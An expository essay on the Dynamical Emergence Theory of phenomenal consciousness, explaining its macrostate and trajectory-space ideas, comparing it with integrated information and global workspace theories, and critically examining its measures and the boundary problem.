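# The Dynamical Emergence Theory of phenomenal consciousness

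## The question the theory answers and the ideas it starts from

Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET) is a theory of phenomenal consciousness, which is basic felt experience such as seeing red or tasting salt. Roy Moyal, Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman set it out in their 2020 paper *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, published in *Minds and Machines*. They try to explain how much experience a physical system has, and what that experience is like, by the mathematical shape of the system's activity over time.

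The Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET) is meant to explain what makes a physical process an experience. Brain activity alone is not enough, since brains stay active under anaesthesia, when people typically feel nothing, and much of what a waking brain does is unconscious. Since 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the neural correlates of consciousness, researchers have learned a good deal about which brain activity accompanies reported experience. That leaves open why one kind of activity should feel like something and another kind should not. In an earlier outline, *Dynamical emergence of phenomenal consciousness*, Moyal and Edelman asked "what does phenomenal awareness consist in?" and complained that theories of consciousness rarely address the question explicitly. By contrast, Mudrik and colleagues (2025), who compare the competing theories, write that all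 of them strive to explain the mechanisms underlying phenomenal experience. Perhaps the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. Researchers could find a mechanism that reliably accompanies experience and still be unable to say what experience is, which is what DET is supposed to explain.

According to the theory, the activity of a large system such as a brain lingers in some patterns before moving on to others, and this sorts its many detailed states into a smaller number of large-scale ones. An experience is the system's path through those large-scale states over a stretch of time. What the experience is like depends on how the states resemble one another and which of them lead to which, while how much experience there is depends on how intricate the underlying path is. Neither depends on anyone outside the system interpreting its activity.

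DET leaves out the self and the awareness of being aware, both of which the word "consciousness" often covers. An animal that feels pain but has no notion of itself as the one in pain would count as conscious in DET's sense. Moyal and Edelman accept that a full theory of human consciousness would have to add the self and its basis in the brain. The restriction makes testing somewhat awkward, because experimenters usually rely on some kind of report to find out what people see. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different picture and the viewer indicates which one is currently visible. A viewer who can do that may already have more than the basic awareness that DET is about.

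### States, trajectories and macrostates

We can describe the state of two neurons, A and B, at any moment by how fast each one fires. If A fires 40 times a second and B fires 5 times, the state is (40, 5). With A's rate on one axis and B's on the other, each possible state is a point on a plane, which is the system's state space. Recordings of more neurons work the same way but need more axes. In *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex*, the state of the neural population is a point in 627 dimensions, one for the firing rate of each neuron.

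As the rates change, the point moves, and the path it takes is a trajectory. Suppose five measurements, 100 milliseconds apart, give (40, 5), (38, 8), (22, 21), (9, 36) and (6, 41). These are ten numbers, so one can also treat the whole trajectory as a single point in a space of ten dimensions (in general N × M, for N elements and M time steps). The trajectory space is the set of points representing all the trajectories of a given duration that the system can produce in its present regime. Wakefulness and deep sleep are different regimes, and the same neurons can have a different trajectory space in each.

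The shape of this set matters for DET. If A and B inhibit each other strongly, they cannot both fire fast at once. Trajectories then tend to fall into groups, depending on whether A fires faster throughout, B does, or the faster neuron changes along the way. Much of the ten-dimensional space stays empty. If the two neurons instead fired independently and every sequence of rates were possible, the trajectories would fill the space evenly, and any border an observer drew between groups would be arbitrary.

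Coarse-graining means grouping many detailed states into a few classes, called macrostates. For the mutually inhibiting pair, the obvious macrostates are "A ahead" and "B ahead", and the episode above becomes A, A, A, B, B. In DET, the system's own dynamics, rather than the experimenter's convenience, must determine where one macrostate ends and the next begins. The mathematics of partitions, covered later, makes this precise. Moyal and colleagues suspect that the waking brain provides these boundaries through metastability, meaning that it stays in one coordinated pattern of activity for a while, then shifts abruptly to another, and never settles permanently.

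### Computation without a computer

The Dynamical Emergence Theory holds that the mind, including consciousness, is computational. Computation here means any pattern of transitions among well-defined states, whether the states are discrete, as in a chip, or vary continuously, as in a swinging pendulum. The theory therefore does not imply that brains work like laptops.

Edelman (2008), in *On the Nature of Minds*, has a helpful example. A brick hangs from a spring; elsewhere, charge flows back and forth in a circuit made of a coil and a capacitor. The equations are

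- brick: m d²x/dt² = −kx, with solution x = x₀ cos(ωt), where ω = √(k/m)
- circuit: L d²q/dt² = −q/C, with solution q = q₀ cos(ωt), where ω = 1/√(LC)

Here x is the brick's displacement, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring; q is the charge, L the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance. A 1-kilogram brick on a spring with a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre oscillates at ω = 2 radians per second, as does the charge in a circuit with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitance of 0.25 farads. If the charge represents the brick's position, the two systems compute the same function of time, although they have no parts in common. This is an example of multiple realizability, the idea that the same computation can occur in different materials.

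Moyal and Edelman argue that if experience is a kind of computation, it too must depend on how a system's states are organized and not on what the system is made of. They add that an organism keeps its identity and functions while metabolism continually replaces its molecules. But metabolism mostly swaps a molecule for another of the same kind, so this shows that the particular molecules do not matter but leaves open whether their kind does. The case for experience in other materials therefore rests almost entirely on the premise that experience is computation.

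Another worry is that computation in this broad sense is everywhere. Edelman himself says that a stone rolling down a hill computes its position and velocity. The philosopher John Searle and others have objected that the parts of any sufficiently complex object, at a single moment, can be matched to the state of almost any computation, including the one going on in somebody's brain. Edelman replies that the match has to hold at every step as both systems change, and the chance that the air in a room would continue to match a brain in this way is vanishingly small.

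The reply limits which computations one can attribute to the air, but the stone still computes, and presumably it feels nothing. So DET needs a further condition. In 2008 Edelman held that computation always consists of one system interpreting another, which cannot fully explain experience if experience does not depend on an interpreter. The 2020 paper accordingly distinguishes states whose boundaries come from the system itself from states whose boundaries come from outside rules. Only the first kind can support experience. The paper calls this requirement Inherence and excludes conventional digital computers because of it.

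The last piece of background is the three-level scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in the 1970s for explaining how brains process information. The top level is the problem to be solved. For example, to tell a dark surface from a light one, the visual system has to work with light that is the product of two unknowns, the brightness of the lamp and the reflectance of the surface, so its problem is to split that product into its factors. The middle level is the procedure for doing this, and the lowest is the neurons or circuits that carry it out. Marr's programme had many successes in vision, but Moyal and colleagues think it sidestepped the harder question of how neural activity relates to what seeing is like.

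Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET) applies Marr's levels to consciousness. The problem that consciousness solves is discernment, which means telling "this" from "that" in a way that makes a difference to the system itself. The physical side, called the implementational substrate, is the system's collective dynamics over some stretch of time. The computational substrate is the set of macrostates that emerges from those dynamics. This term may mislead readers who know Marr, because he used "computational" for the top level, where one states the problem, whereas DET uses it for actual states of a physical system.

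### From Shepard's similarities to DET

The geometrical part of the theory goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard. Around 1970 he argued that the relations among internal representations should match the relations among the things they represent, though the representations need not resemble those things. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste. Shepard called this second-order isomorphism, an isomorphism being a one-to-one match that preserves structure.

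In *Neural spaces*, Edelman (2000) proposed that the brain implements Shepard's abstract spaces, with each pattern of activity across many neurons as a point and distances between points reflecting similarities among things. In behavioural experiments that supported this idea, researchers had built sets of shapes with a known layout, asked people how similar the shapes looked, and recovered the layout from the answers. Edelman conceded that comparable evidence from neurons was very scarce, and that behaviour alone could not show that a neural space was real.

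Fekete supplied a way to measure such spaces. In 2009, Fekete and three colleagues reported that arousal increases the "representational capacity" of cortical tissue, and in 2010 Fekete defined that capacity more generally by the complexity of the activity a system can produce. *Towards a computational theory of experience* (Fekete and Edelman, 2011) then combined the two lines of work in what became the Geometric Theory (GT). The match is now between the structure of a system's trajectory space and the structure of its experience, rather than between representations and things in the world, so it can also hold in a dream.

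Fekete and Edelman argued for using trajectories because they considered momentary states inadequate. Many theories identify a mental state with a list of how active each neuron is at an instant. Fekete and Edelman object that such a list relies on inactive neurons to shape what a person is experiencing now. For two neurons, A and B, the list (40, 0) differs from (40, 30) only in that B is silent. They also object that the space of all possible lists is homogeneous, with no divisions of its own. The first objection seems weaker, because a silent neuron is still in some physical state and its silence can affect what other neurons do next.

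The 2019 outline recast GT in terms of emergent macrostates, and the 2020 paper developed the new version in full. Moyal and colleagues list four differences from GT.

1. *Amount is separate from capacity.* In GT, as Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, restate it, the richness of experience is constant within a given state of consciousness. But a person can be equally awake in front of a blank wall and in a crowded market. DET lets the amount of experience vary from moment to moment, with the level of consciousness as a ceiling.
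2. *Experience belongs to the macrostates.* GT had left open whether the contents of experience lie in the detailed dynamics or in some coarser description of them. DET places them in the coarser one.
3. *Multiple realizability is explicit.* Two systems, one biological and one artificial, would have the same experience if their macrostates and transitions matched, even if they differed in the detail underneath.
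4. *No physical level is privileged.* Causal structure may span several scales at once, so there is no need to hunt through smaller and smaller ones for "the" level at which consciousness resides.

The fourth change raises the question of what keeps a brain from having many experiences. The outline treats every level with collective dynamics of its own as a candidate substrate of experience, and a brain presumably has several such levels. Fekete and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that a measure of consciousness may apply to parts of a brain, or to groups of people, as readily as to a single person.

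### Two better-known theories

Integrated Information Theory (IIT), originated by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible causal structure. The amount of consciousness, Phi, reflects how much that structure exceeds what the parts have when the system is divided. IIT holds that among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest Phi is conscious. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) maintain that this structure fully accounts for the quality of an experience. Moyal and colleagues agree with IIT that experience must be intrinsic and structured, but they reject the rule that only one of the overlapping sets can be conscious, because they hold that descriptions at several levels can be valid of one system at the same time.

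Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed into an account of the brain, ties consciousness to the sharing of information. Many specialized processes run in parallel without awareness, and a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. DET's proponents present their work as a complement to this theory, but they question why wide sharing should feel like anything and whether every widely shared representation is conscious. Moyal and Edelman say that workspace theorists focus on information processing at the expense of what experience is like.

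That complaint is only partly fair. Fleming and Shea (2024) argue that workspace theories can accommodate a space of qualities in which a person experiences relations among actual experiences, which is close to the structure that Moyal and colleagues want. If experiments showed that the whole structure affects how an experience feels, versions that require the workspace to re-represent all of it would have more trouble. On the "why" question, Moyal and colleagues say that one must look to the functional role of conscious states, which they find in transitions among macrostates that have effects of their own. But broadcasting has a function too, and a critic can equally ask why moving between macrostates should feel like anything. Moyal and colleagues posit that it does when the macrostates are intrinsic to the system and their structure matches that of experience, but they do not derive this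 from anything more basic.

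## When a physical process counts as an experience

Moyal and colleagues build their account on two requirements. The first, Inherence, is that whether a system has an experience, and which one, is a fact about the system itself, independent of anyone's interpretation. The same must then hold for the physical features that realize the experience. The second, Structure, is that the relations among a system's experiences must match the relations among its macrostates and the transitions between them. If orange looks closer to red than to blue, the macrostate for orange should be closer to the one for red than to the one for blue. This match depends on discernment, which the system's own dynamics must provide.

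Moyal and colleagues then go much further and posit that the two conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, so that any physical system whose macrostate transitions intrinsically implement discernment has some degree of experience. They give no argument for sufficiency, which doesn't follow from necessity. For example, a fire needs both fuel and oxygen, but a room can contain both without burning.

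In their 2019 outline, Moyal and Edelman listed effectiveness, the idea that experience makes a difference to what happens next, as a third requirement. In the 2020 paper, it follows from the other definitions, because the macrostates that the theory accepts must help to predict the system's future. This removes an assumption but relies on a close link between predicting and causing. One thing can predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. To address this problem, they borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionate causation, on which the cause of an effect includes what made the difference and leaves out detail that did not.

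An experience is a path through the computational substrate, which must emerge from a suitable implementational substrate. In the 2019 outline, parts count as a system only if they all interact causally. The molecules of a gas in a container do interact, but Moyal and Edelman hold that the gas cannot have experiences because the molecules' joint trajectory space has no meaningful structure.

### Partitions that the dynamics respects

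A coarse-graining partitions the state space into cells. Even four states can be partitioned in 15 ways, so DET needs a rule for choosing a partition. Moyal and colleagues require a Markov partition or a generating partition.

A simple deterministic system illustrates Markov partitions. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step and drops any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the sequence begins 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. Cutting the interval at 0.5 gives a left cell, L, and a right cell, R. Doubling stretches each cell over the whole interval, and boundaries land on boundaries. This is a Markov partition, so once the present cell is known, knowing the earlier ones does not help predict the next. A cut at 0.4 does not have this property. If the starting numbers are spread evenly, a number now in the upper cell has a 1/2 chance of moving to the lower cell if it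 was in the lower cell one step earlier, but only a 1/4 chance if it was already in the upper cell.

The cut at 0.5 is also generating. From 0.3 the cells run L, R, L, L, R, R, matching the first binary digits of 0.3 (0.010011…), and no other starting number gives the same infinite sequence. According to *Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics*, one can recognize a generating partition by its entropy rate, the new information per step, which is the highest of any partition of the system. Here the maximum is 1 bit per step.

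Moyal and colleagues want DET to allow systems whose detailed dynamics are not equivalent to share an experience. A generating partition is poorly suited to this aim because its sequence of cells identifies the underlying trajectory, so the coarse description loses nothing in the long run. Two systems with the same sequences could be made of different materials, but their detailed dynamics would have to be equivalent. The version for noisy systems suits this aim better. Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008) call it a Markov coarse-graining in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*. It can permanently discard detail as long as the present macrostate contains all the available information about future macrostates.

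### Four microstates and two ways to group them

Suppose a system has four microstates, a1, a2, b1 and b2, and moves among them with these probabilities:

| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| b1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| b2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Grouping the microstates by letter gives two macrostates, A and B. A system in either microstate of A has a 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 chance of being in A at the next step. The system stays in a macrostate for 50 steps on average. The macrostate process is Markov because, once we know that the system is in A, its history doesn't help predict the next macrostate.

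Grouping by number, with a1 and b1 in one class and a2 and b2 in the other, also gives a Markov process. But from any microstate, the chance of landing in the first class is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5. The present number therefore gives no information about the next number, whereas the present letter gives about 0.86 of the 1 bit needed to specify the next letter. So the Markov condition alone cannot pick out the macrostates. Adding the generating condition would not help in general, since L and R in the doubling example also follow one another like tosses of a fair coin.

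Predictiveness is one way to separate the two groupings, but it must be defined carefully, because a single macrostate containing everything predicts itself perfectly. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore therefore look for the coarsest partition that keeps all the available information about future measurements. They put two histories in the same class if each possible future is equally likely after either one. An observer who can see all four microstates finds that a1 and a2 have identical futures, as do b1 and b2, and so groups them into A and B.

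Looking for metastable macrostates gives the same result. Allefeld and colleagues identify sets of microstates that the system rarely leaves. They use the eigenvalues of the table of probabilities, which measure how slowly different kinds of imbalance die away. The eigenvalues here are 1, 0.96, 0 and 0. An imbalance between A and B shrinks by only 4% per step, while one within a pair disappears in one step. The two eigenvalues at or near 1 indicate two macrostates. Allefeld and colleagues also have to exclude the single all-inclusive macrostate explicitly, because it always scores best on their measure.

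The example also illustrates proportionate causation. If the system is in A now, that is because it was in A a moment ago. It made no difference that the system was in a1 rather than a2.

### Where the observer comes back in

To find macrostates, someone must first decide what to measure, which seems to conflict with Inherence. Moyal and Edelman acknowledge this but reply that the first choice is only a starting approximation. Relying on Shalizi and Moore, they argue that the scientist refines this choice until it yields an optimal set of macrostates, and that the final description is then more than an observer's way of seeing the system.

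Shalizi and Moore claim less than that. They prove that the refinement has a unique result given the initial measurements, but say that different initial measurements will generally lead to different macrostates. The four-state system shows how much the choice of measurements can matter. An observer whose instrument registers only the number, 1 or 2, sees a series of fair coin tosses. Past results don't help predict the next one, so the procedure puts all histories into one class and stops, and the observer never discovers A and B, however long they keep measuring.

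Starting from the complete microstate, which leaves nothing out, works for the four-state system because some of its microstates are interchangeable. In a real physical system, the exact microstate is usually already the best predictor of its own future, so there is nothing to merge. Coarse macrostates then appear only when someone decides which details of the future do not need predicting.

I think metastability offers DET a better defence, because how long a system stays in a region of its state space does not depend on what anyone wants to predict. But metastability does not always single out one partition. Allefeld and colleagues simulated a noisy system that had four resting points and jumped more often in one direction than in the other. Their measure of how clearly a given number of macrostates stands out was 5.02 for four and 4.55 for two, where each of the two combined a pair of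 the four.

With brain data, researchers must also choose how to describe the signal, and that choice can change how many macrostates they find. The same researchers analysed 71 minutes of usable EEG, recorded at 19 electrodes, from a patient with petit-mal epilepsy, whose short seizures left the patient unresponsive. They expected two macrostates but found three in the raw voltages, and the system switched rapidly among all three during seizures. When they instead described each moment by the direction and strength of the dominant oscillation, they found two macrostates that closely matched seizure and normal activity. When they used direction alone, no number of macrostates stood out. Recovering a mental difference from EEG alone with an algorithm is impressive, but the analysis covered only one patient, and the researchers revised their description of the data after seeing that the first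 one had not given the expected result.

Moyal and Edelman predict that if researchers rank candidate macrostates by predictiveness, similar patterns will emerge from EEG, brain imaging and electrodes inside the brain. Such agreement would be good evidence that the macrostates belong to the brain, but it would not establish that they are the only ones that do.

### Very simple systems

If Inherence and Structure are sufficient for experience, a great many things may have experiences. For example, the two mutually inhibiting neurons discussed earlier could be kept alive in a dish, where each is more active for a while before the other takes over. The pair's dynamics defines two macrostates independently of any observer, and the transitions between them have effects. Taken literally, the theory seems to imply that this pair has a minimal experience with two possible contents.

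Structure is hard to use against this conclusion. It requires a match between experience and macrostates, which we can check in people because they tell us which things look alike. With two neurons in a dish, we have only the macrostates. That leaves intrinsic discernment as the working test, and the pair appears to pass it.

Gas in a container is a more complicated case than the 2019 outline suggests, because it has an emergent macroscopic variable by Shalizi and Moore's definition. They call a coarse description emergent when it can be predicted more efficiently than the fine one. For a cubic centimetre of argon, they estimate that 87% of the information in its internal energy is relevant to the future at a time step of one millisecond, compared with 50% for the exact microstate at a time step of one nanosecond. Moyal and Edelman can still exclude the gas because its energy only fluctuates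 around one equilibrium and so doesn't separate a "this" from a "that", but the exclusion then depends on how much structure is enough for an experience.

In 2016, Fekete and colleagues left the lower limit open. They asked whether organisms without nervous systems, single cells, plants or even molecules might qualify, and allowed that there might be a "proto-consciousness" about which we could say very little. Moyal and colleagues could accept this and say that two neurons have a tiny capacity for experience, or they could set a threshold or add a condition. One candidate is valuation, which the 2020 paper describes as closely connected with discernment. Valuation means that some outcomes are better or worse for the system, and presumably none are for two neurons in a dish. But valuation is not among the theory's stated conditions, so requiring it would change the theory.

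### Whether matching structure explains feeling

In 2012 Edelman presented the ideas behind the Geometric Theory at a summer institute on consciousness in Montreal. In a comment on the talk, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected that dancing is just a sum of doings and that feeling is not. Edelman replied to him.

Harnad grants Edelman, for the sake of argument, that every just noticeable difference, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a person can detect, has a corresponding difference in neural activity. Judging that two colours differ is something a person does, and firing is something neurons do, so the correspondence links one kind of doing to another. The person also feels the difference, and that feeling corresponds to the neural activity too, but the correspondence does not explain how or why the judgement feels like anything.

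Edelman answered that the theory claims feelings are identical to the dynamics of systems that meet certain mathematical criteria, and that for anyone who accepts this kind of claim in principle, the rest is detail. Harnad did not accept it, and the exchange more or less ended there.

Edelman can reasonably identify feelings with macrostates without deriving the identity from a deeper fact. Physicists do the same when they identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules' motion. They accept that identity because molecular motion accounts for what temperature does, such as making a gas expand, and we usually justify identities this way. But Harnad (2012), in the abstract of another talk at the institute, maintains that feeling keeps turning out to be superfluous in any causal explanation of doing. If he is right, macrostates could explain everything a person does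 and we would still have no reason to identify them with feelings. Showing that macrostates have effects does not settle the matter, because whether the feeling has those effects depends on whether the identity is true.

This objection applies to physical theories of consciousness in general, so it gives little reason to prefer one of DET's rivals. DET's reliance on structure creates a narrower problem. In the four-state system, exchanging A and B throughout leaves every probability the same. If being in A feels different from being in B, the structure determines that the feelings differ, but not which feeling goes with which macrostate. Moyal and colleagues might reply that human experience is irregular enough for every quality to have a unique place in it, so no such exchange is possible. That may be true of people, but it would not solve the problem for the simple, symmetrical systems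 that appear to qualify as conscious under the sufficiency claim.

### Which system has the experience

Suppose a person's brain meets all the conditions. The part of the brain that includes everything except one neuron has nearly the same dynamics, so does that part have a second, nearly identical experience? Fekete and colleagues call this the boundary problem and distinguish three forms. A measure that counts a system as conscious may also count many of its subsystems, the same system with irrelevant parts added, and groups of conscious systems.

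Three years earlier, in *I am what I am*, Edelman and Fekete (2013) had concluded that the problem was not a real one. They compared the brain to a choir singing a symphony, in which the sopranos sing too, though their part is less complex than the whole. Every subset of a brain's neurons likewise contributes to the overall dynamics, and they argued that treating each subset as a separate self is an arbitrary choice made from outside the system. The comparison is appealing but circular. A soprano section is itself a choir, so the comparison doesn't explain why a large subset of neurons is not itself an experiencer.

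The 2016 paper takes the problem more seriously and proposes a test. Let φ be a measure of the property that matters for consciousness. Divide a system S into a part s and the remainder r, and work out φ for each when it runs without the other. The part s is a "proper part" if

φ(s) + φ(r) ≠ φ(S).

If the whole of S scores 10 and its two pieces score 4 and 3, the pieces belong together because their scores add up to less than 10. If S is a brain plus a pebble, the pieces might score 10 and 0, which add up to the score of the whole, so the pebble does not belong. The property is "systemic" for S if every possible part is a proper part and S is not a proper part of anything larger. In the Geometric Theory, φ describes the shape of the trajectory space, and "adding" means combining the spaces that the separated pieces produce.

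The inequality seems too easy to satisfy. Two people in conversation affect each other's brains, and with a finely graded φ almost any influence would make the sum differ at least slightly from the whole. A measure that counts features of a shape might be less sensitive to such small differences. Fekete and colleagues raise a practical difficulty with testing whether the brain stem contributes to experience. One would have to see what the rest of the brain does without it, but removing it is catastrophic. The damage may show that the brain stem takes part in experience, or only that it keeps the other parts working.

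Fekete and colleagues apply the idea to two well-known cases. One is the Chinese gym, in which a roomful of people who know no Chinese act out a neural network that converses in Chinese, with each person playing one unit. Some philosophers would say that the group understands Chinese. Fekete and colleagues reply that the group does not implement the network, because an implementation must respond correctly under all normal conditions and nothing forces a person to follow the rules every time. But neurons are unreliable too, and the 2016 paper allows for noise in the systems it describes, so a sufficiently disciplined group might be no less reliable than a brain.

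The second case is the United States. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the country is probably conscious, given the complexity of the interactions among its people. Fekete and colleagues answer that an individual brain has the same trajectory space whether or not one counts it as part of the nation, so the nation's space is just the sum of its citizens'. They add that interactions among people are much sparser than those among neurons. They think that if engineers gradually wired brains together densely enough, the individual minds would fade out and a single larger one would replace them.

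Much depends here on treating what other people say and do as input to a brain. For a swarm of bees, the 2016 paper notes that a modeller can treat the other bees either as inputs or as part of the equations for each bee's brain, and may need to explore both. The same choice arises for people. If the answer changes with the choice, the boundary depends on the modeller, which violates Inherence. Fekete and colleagues also admitted that they had no concrete example of a system, even a model, that provably has the property the test requires.

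### One privileged level or several

IIT answers these questions with its exclusion rule, under which only the highest-scoring of several overlapping candidates is conscious. The rule applies to scales of description as well as sets of elements. If a brain scored 10, the same brain without one neuron 9.9, and a pair of people talking 3, only the whole brain would be conscious.

Edelman and Fekete objected that IIT selects the set of elements with the most integrated information "by fiat". The later paper adds that more than one set might reach the maximum, and that the selected set could in principle jump from one brain region to another between moments, which would make it hard to explain how a person follows a long train of thought. In 2016, researchers could calculate integrated information only for systems of about 12 two-state elements, so they could not check whether this would happen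 in a brain.

Moyal and colleagues have reasonable grounds for rejecting the rule, at least when it comes to description. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) compares describing a complex system at a single scale to presenting a flat slice of an object as if it were the whole. It mentions, as one possible response, the view that no level of causation is privileged. For example, the simple system with four resting points can be described accurately with either two or four macrostates.

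It is harder to say whether that system would have one experience or two. If the levels are nested, DET could plausibly answer that there is one experience, whose coarse and fine structure corresponds to the coarse and fine macrostates. An experience of crimson, for example, is also an experience of red and of colour. Moyal and colleagues appeal to this layered character of experience when they say that their theory eases the boundary problem.

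The answer does not extend to systems that merely overlap, because neither a single hemisphere nor a brain missing one neuron is a coarser description of the whole brain. If such a subsystem has its own intrinsic macrostates, the sufficiency claim implies that it has its own experience. DET cannot rule this experience out because it has neither an exclusion rule nor a working test for systemic properties.

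## Measuring how much and what kind of experience a system has

Moyal and colleagues propose three measures, the first two of which are meant to be single numbers. Representational capacity (RC) is the complexity of a system's trajectory space, and they take it as a sign of the level of consciousness, from coma to full alertness. The amount of experience (AE) is the topological complexity of the trajectory the system actually takes. Topology deals with features of a shape, such as loops and cavities, that survive stretching and bending. The nature of experience (NE) is a structure, consisting of the similarities among macrostates and the graph of transitions between them.

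They separate amount from capacity because a richer scene can enrich experience while arousal stays the same. As evidence, they cite EEG research in which the dimensionality of the brain's response often rose with the picture's geometric complexity. In the 2019 outline, Moyal and Edelman did not make this separation and expected the amount of experience to vary with capacity.

### Capacity and the shape of trajectory space

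DET takes its definition of RC from Fekete (2010). A researcher starts with recordings labelled by state, such as "anaesthetized" or "awake", calculates several measures of complexity for each trajectory, and combines them into a weighted sum called the state indicator function, which is higher for more complex trajectories. Trajectories with the same value form a level set. For example, if the function were F(x, y) = x² + y², the level set for the value 1 would be a circle of radius 1. Each state of arousal has a characteristic value and therefore its own level set. RC depends on both the topology of that set and the complexity of its trajectories.

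Homology is the branch of topology that counts holes. A circle has one loop, a hollow sphere has one cavity, and the surface of a ring doughnut has two independent loops and a cavity. Recordings supply only scattered points, which have no loops until some of them are joined. Persistent homology joins points that lie within a given distance of each other, then varies that distance and tracks the range over which each hole exists, so researchers don't have to choose a single distance.

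Twelve points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. We join any two that are no farther apart than a threshold, and fill in the triangle between any three that are all joined. Neighbouring points are 2 sin 15° ≈ 0.52 apart, so below that threshold there are 12 separate pieces. At 0.52 the neighbours join, forming one piece with one loop. Raising the threshold further adds triangles around the rim, but the loop stays open until the threshold reaches 2 sin 60° ≈ 1.73, the distance between points four places apart. Three such points then form a triangle across the centre, which fills in the loop. The loop therefore lasts over a threshold range of about 1.21.

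In a square grid of points with the same spacing of 0.52, each small square becomes a loop at 0.52. Its diagonals join at 0.73 and fill it, so the loop lasts over a range of only 0.21. These loops come from the spacing of the sample, since the area that the grid covers has no hole in it, so a hole that lasts over a wider range is better evidence of a real one.

Holes matter in DET because an evenly filled trajectory space, like a solid cube, has no borders except those an observer draws, so a system that produces such a space has no experience. Fekete and colleagues compare the need for holes to drawing with a single colour of ink, which requires leaving some of the page blank.

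Holes do not always supply borders, though. The circle has a hole, but all its points are alike, so a cut between two arcs is as arbitrary as a cut through the cube. *Arousal increases the representational capacity of cortical tissue* (Fekete, Pitowsky and colleagues, 2009) makes a similar point. It notes that one can smoothly warp any image or sound into any other, so spaces of brain activity probably form a single connected piece, and it argues that loops and cavities still give such a space a structure that a system can learn and act on. That seems right for hues, which form a circle with an order but no sharp borders. DET therefore needs something besides topology, such as metastability, to define the borders between macrostates.

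They also considered the possibility that the brain uses an arbitrary code, in which activity that looks like evenly spread noise could carry a great deal of information, given a suitable decoder. They argued against this by citing experiments in which researchers rerouted a ferret's optic nerve to its auditory cortex, which then developed maps of visual orientation and supported sight. The auditory cortex had no inherited decoder for visual signals, so the signals must have had structure that it could learn. This is good evidence about how cortex learns, but it does not show that an unstructured code could never accompany experience.

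Persistent homology counts the holes in each dimension at each scale, but Moyal and colleagues do not say how to turn these counts into one number. They leave open, for example, whether a space with five loops is more complex than a space with two loops and a cavity. Fekete and colleagues even expect that joining the parts of a brain may reduce the number of low-dimensional holes while adding high-dimensional ones. Without a rule for weighing low-dimensional holes against high-dimensional ones, RC can't always rank two systems. *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks* (Moyal and Edelman, 2019) instead treats capacity as the repertoire of separable metastable states that a system may visit, which is easier to count but need not give the same ranking.

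### Amount and the single trajectory

AE raises a different difficulty. A path that never crosses itself has the same topology as a straight line, however tangled it looks. It has loops only if the analyst treats nearby points as joined, as in the circle example. AE therefore depends on how often the path returns close to earlier points and on the time period chosen for the analysis.

Moyal and colleagues justify using one trajectory by a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981. Suppose a researcher can measure only one variable, x, of a system with many. The researcher takes its value now together with its values at earlier moments, separated by a delay τ, and treats the list

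(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …)

as a point in a new space. As t advances, the point traces out a shape. If the system's states lie on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, then a list of 2d + 1 values is generally enough for the new shape to have the same topology as the original.

If the brick on a spring from earlier is released one unit from its rest position, its position is cos(2t), and its full state (position and velocity) runs around a closed loop every 3.14 seconds. With a delay of a quarter of that period, x(t − τ) is sin(2t), so plotting each position against the earlier one gives a circle, which recovers the loop from position alone. With a delay of half a period, the earlier position is −cos(2t), and the plot collapses to a straight line. Adding more values at the same delay does not help.

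Takens's theorem excludes such unlucky delays. It also requires the system to be deterministic and follow fixed rules, with no changing input from outside. The measured variable must reflect the whole system, directly or through its influence on other parts. The recording must be free of noise and long enough to cover the states the system visits. A waking brain meets none of these conditions strictly. Later mathematicians have relaxed some of them, and Moyal and colleagues cite a version that uses several variables at once. They also cite a successful reconstruction of the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, but say the approach still has to be scaled up from toy examples.

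Even where the theorem applies, it recovers the shape of the whole set of states to which the system keeps returning. That shape more naturally describes the system's capacity for experience than what it is experiencing in a given second. A recording long enough for the theorem may average over many experiences, but one short enough to capture a passing experience may not contain enough data to reconstruct anything.

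AE also conflicts with DET's account of multiple realizability. Moyal and colleagues compute AE from the detailed trajectory, not from the path through macrostates, but they hold that two systems with matching macrostates and transitions have the same experience even if their detailed dynamics differ. If one system's detailed path is more convoluted, its AE is higher although its experience is supposed to be identical. Moyal and colleagues could avoid the contradiction by computing AE from the macrostates or by treating it as only a rough indicator. They do describe the measures as empirical and relative, useful for comparing conditions rather than for assigning an absolute amount of experience.

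### Similarity trees and transition graphs

One of NE's two parts is a tree of similarities, in which crimson belongs with other reds, and reds belong with other colours. Building the tree requires a distance between every pair of macrostates. If crimson and scarlet are 1 unit apart and both are 4 units from blue, grouping everything within 2 units puts the two reds together, and grouping everything within 5 units puts all three colours together.

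The other part is a directed graph with a node for each macrostate and an arrow for each transition. Each node also has a duration, because seeing a red dot for 500 milliseconds is different from seeing it for 600. The graph for someone who sees red, then blue, then red again has two nodes with an arrow in each direction between them.

Moyal and colleagues propose trying several distance functions and keeping those that best reflect people's similarity ratings and just noticeable differences. This is reasonable, but agreement between NE and the ratings used to choose the function then proves little. A real test would be to fit the function to ratings of some colours or shapes and then predict the ratings of different ones.

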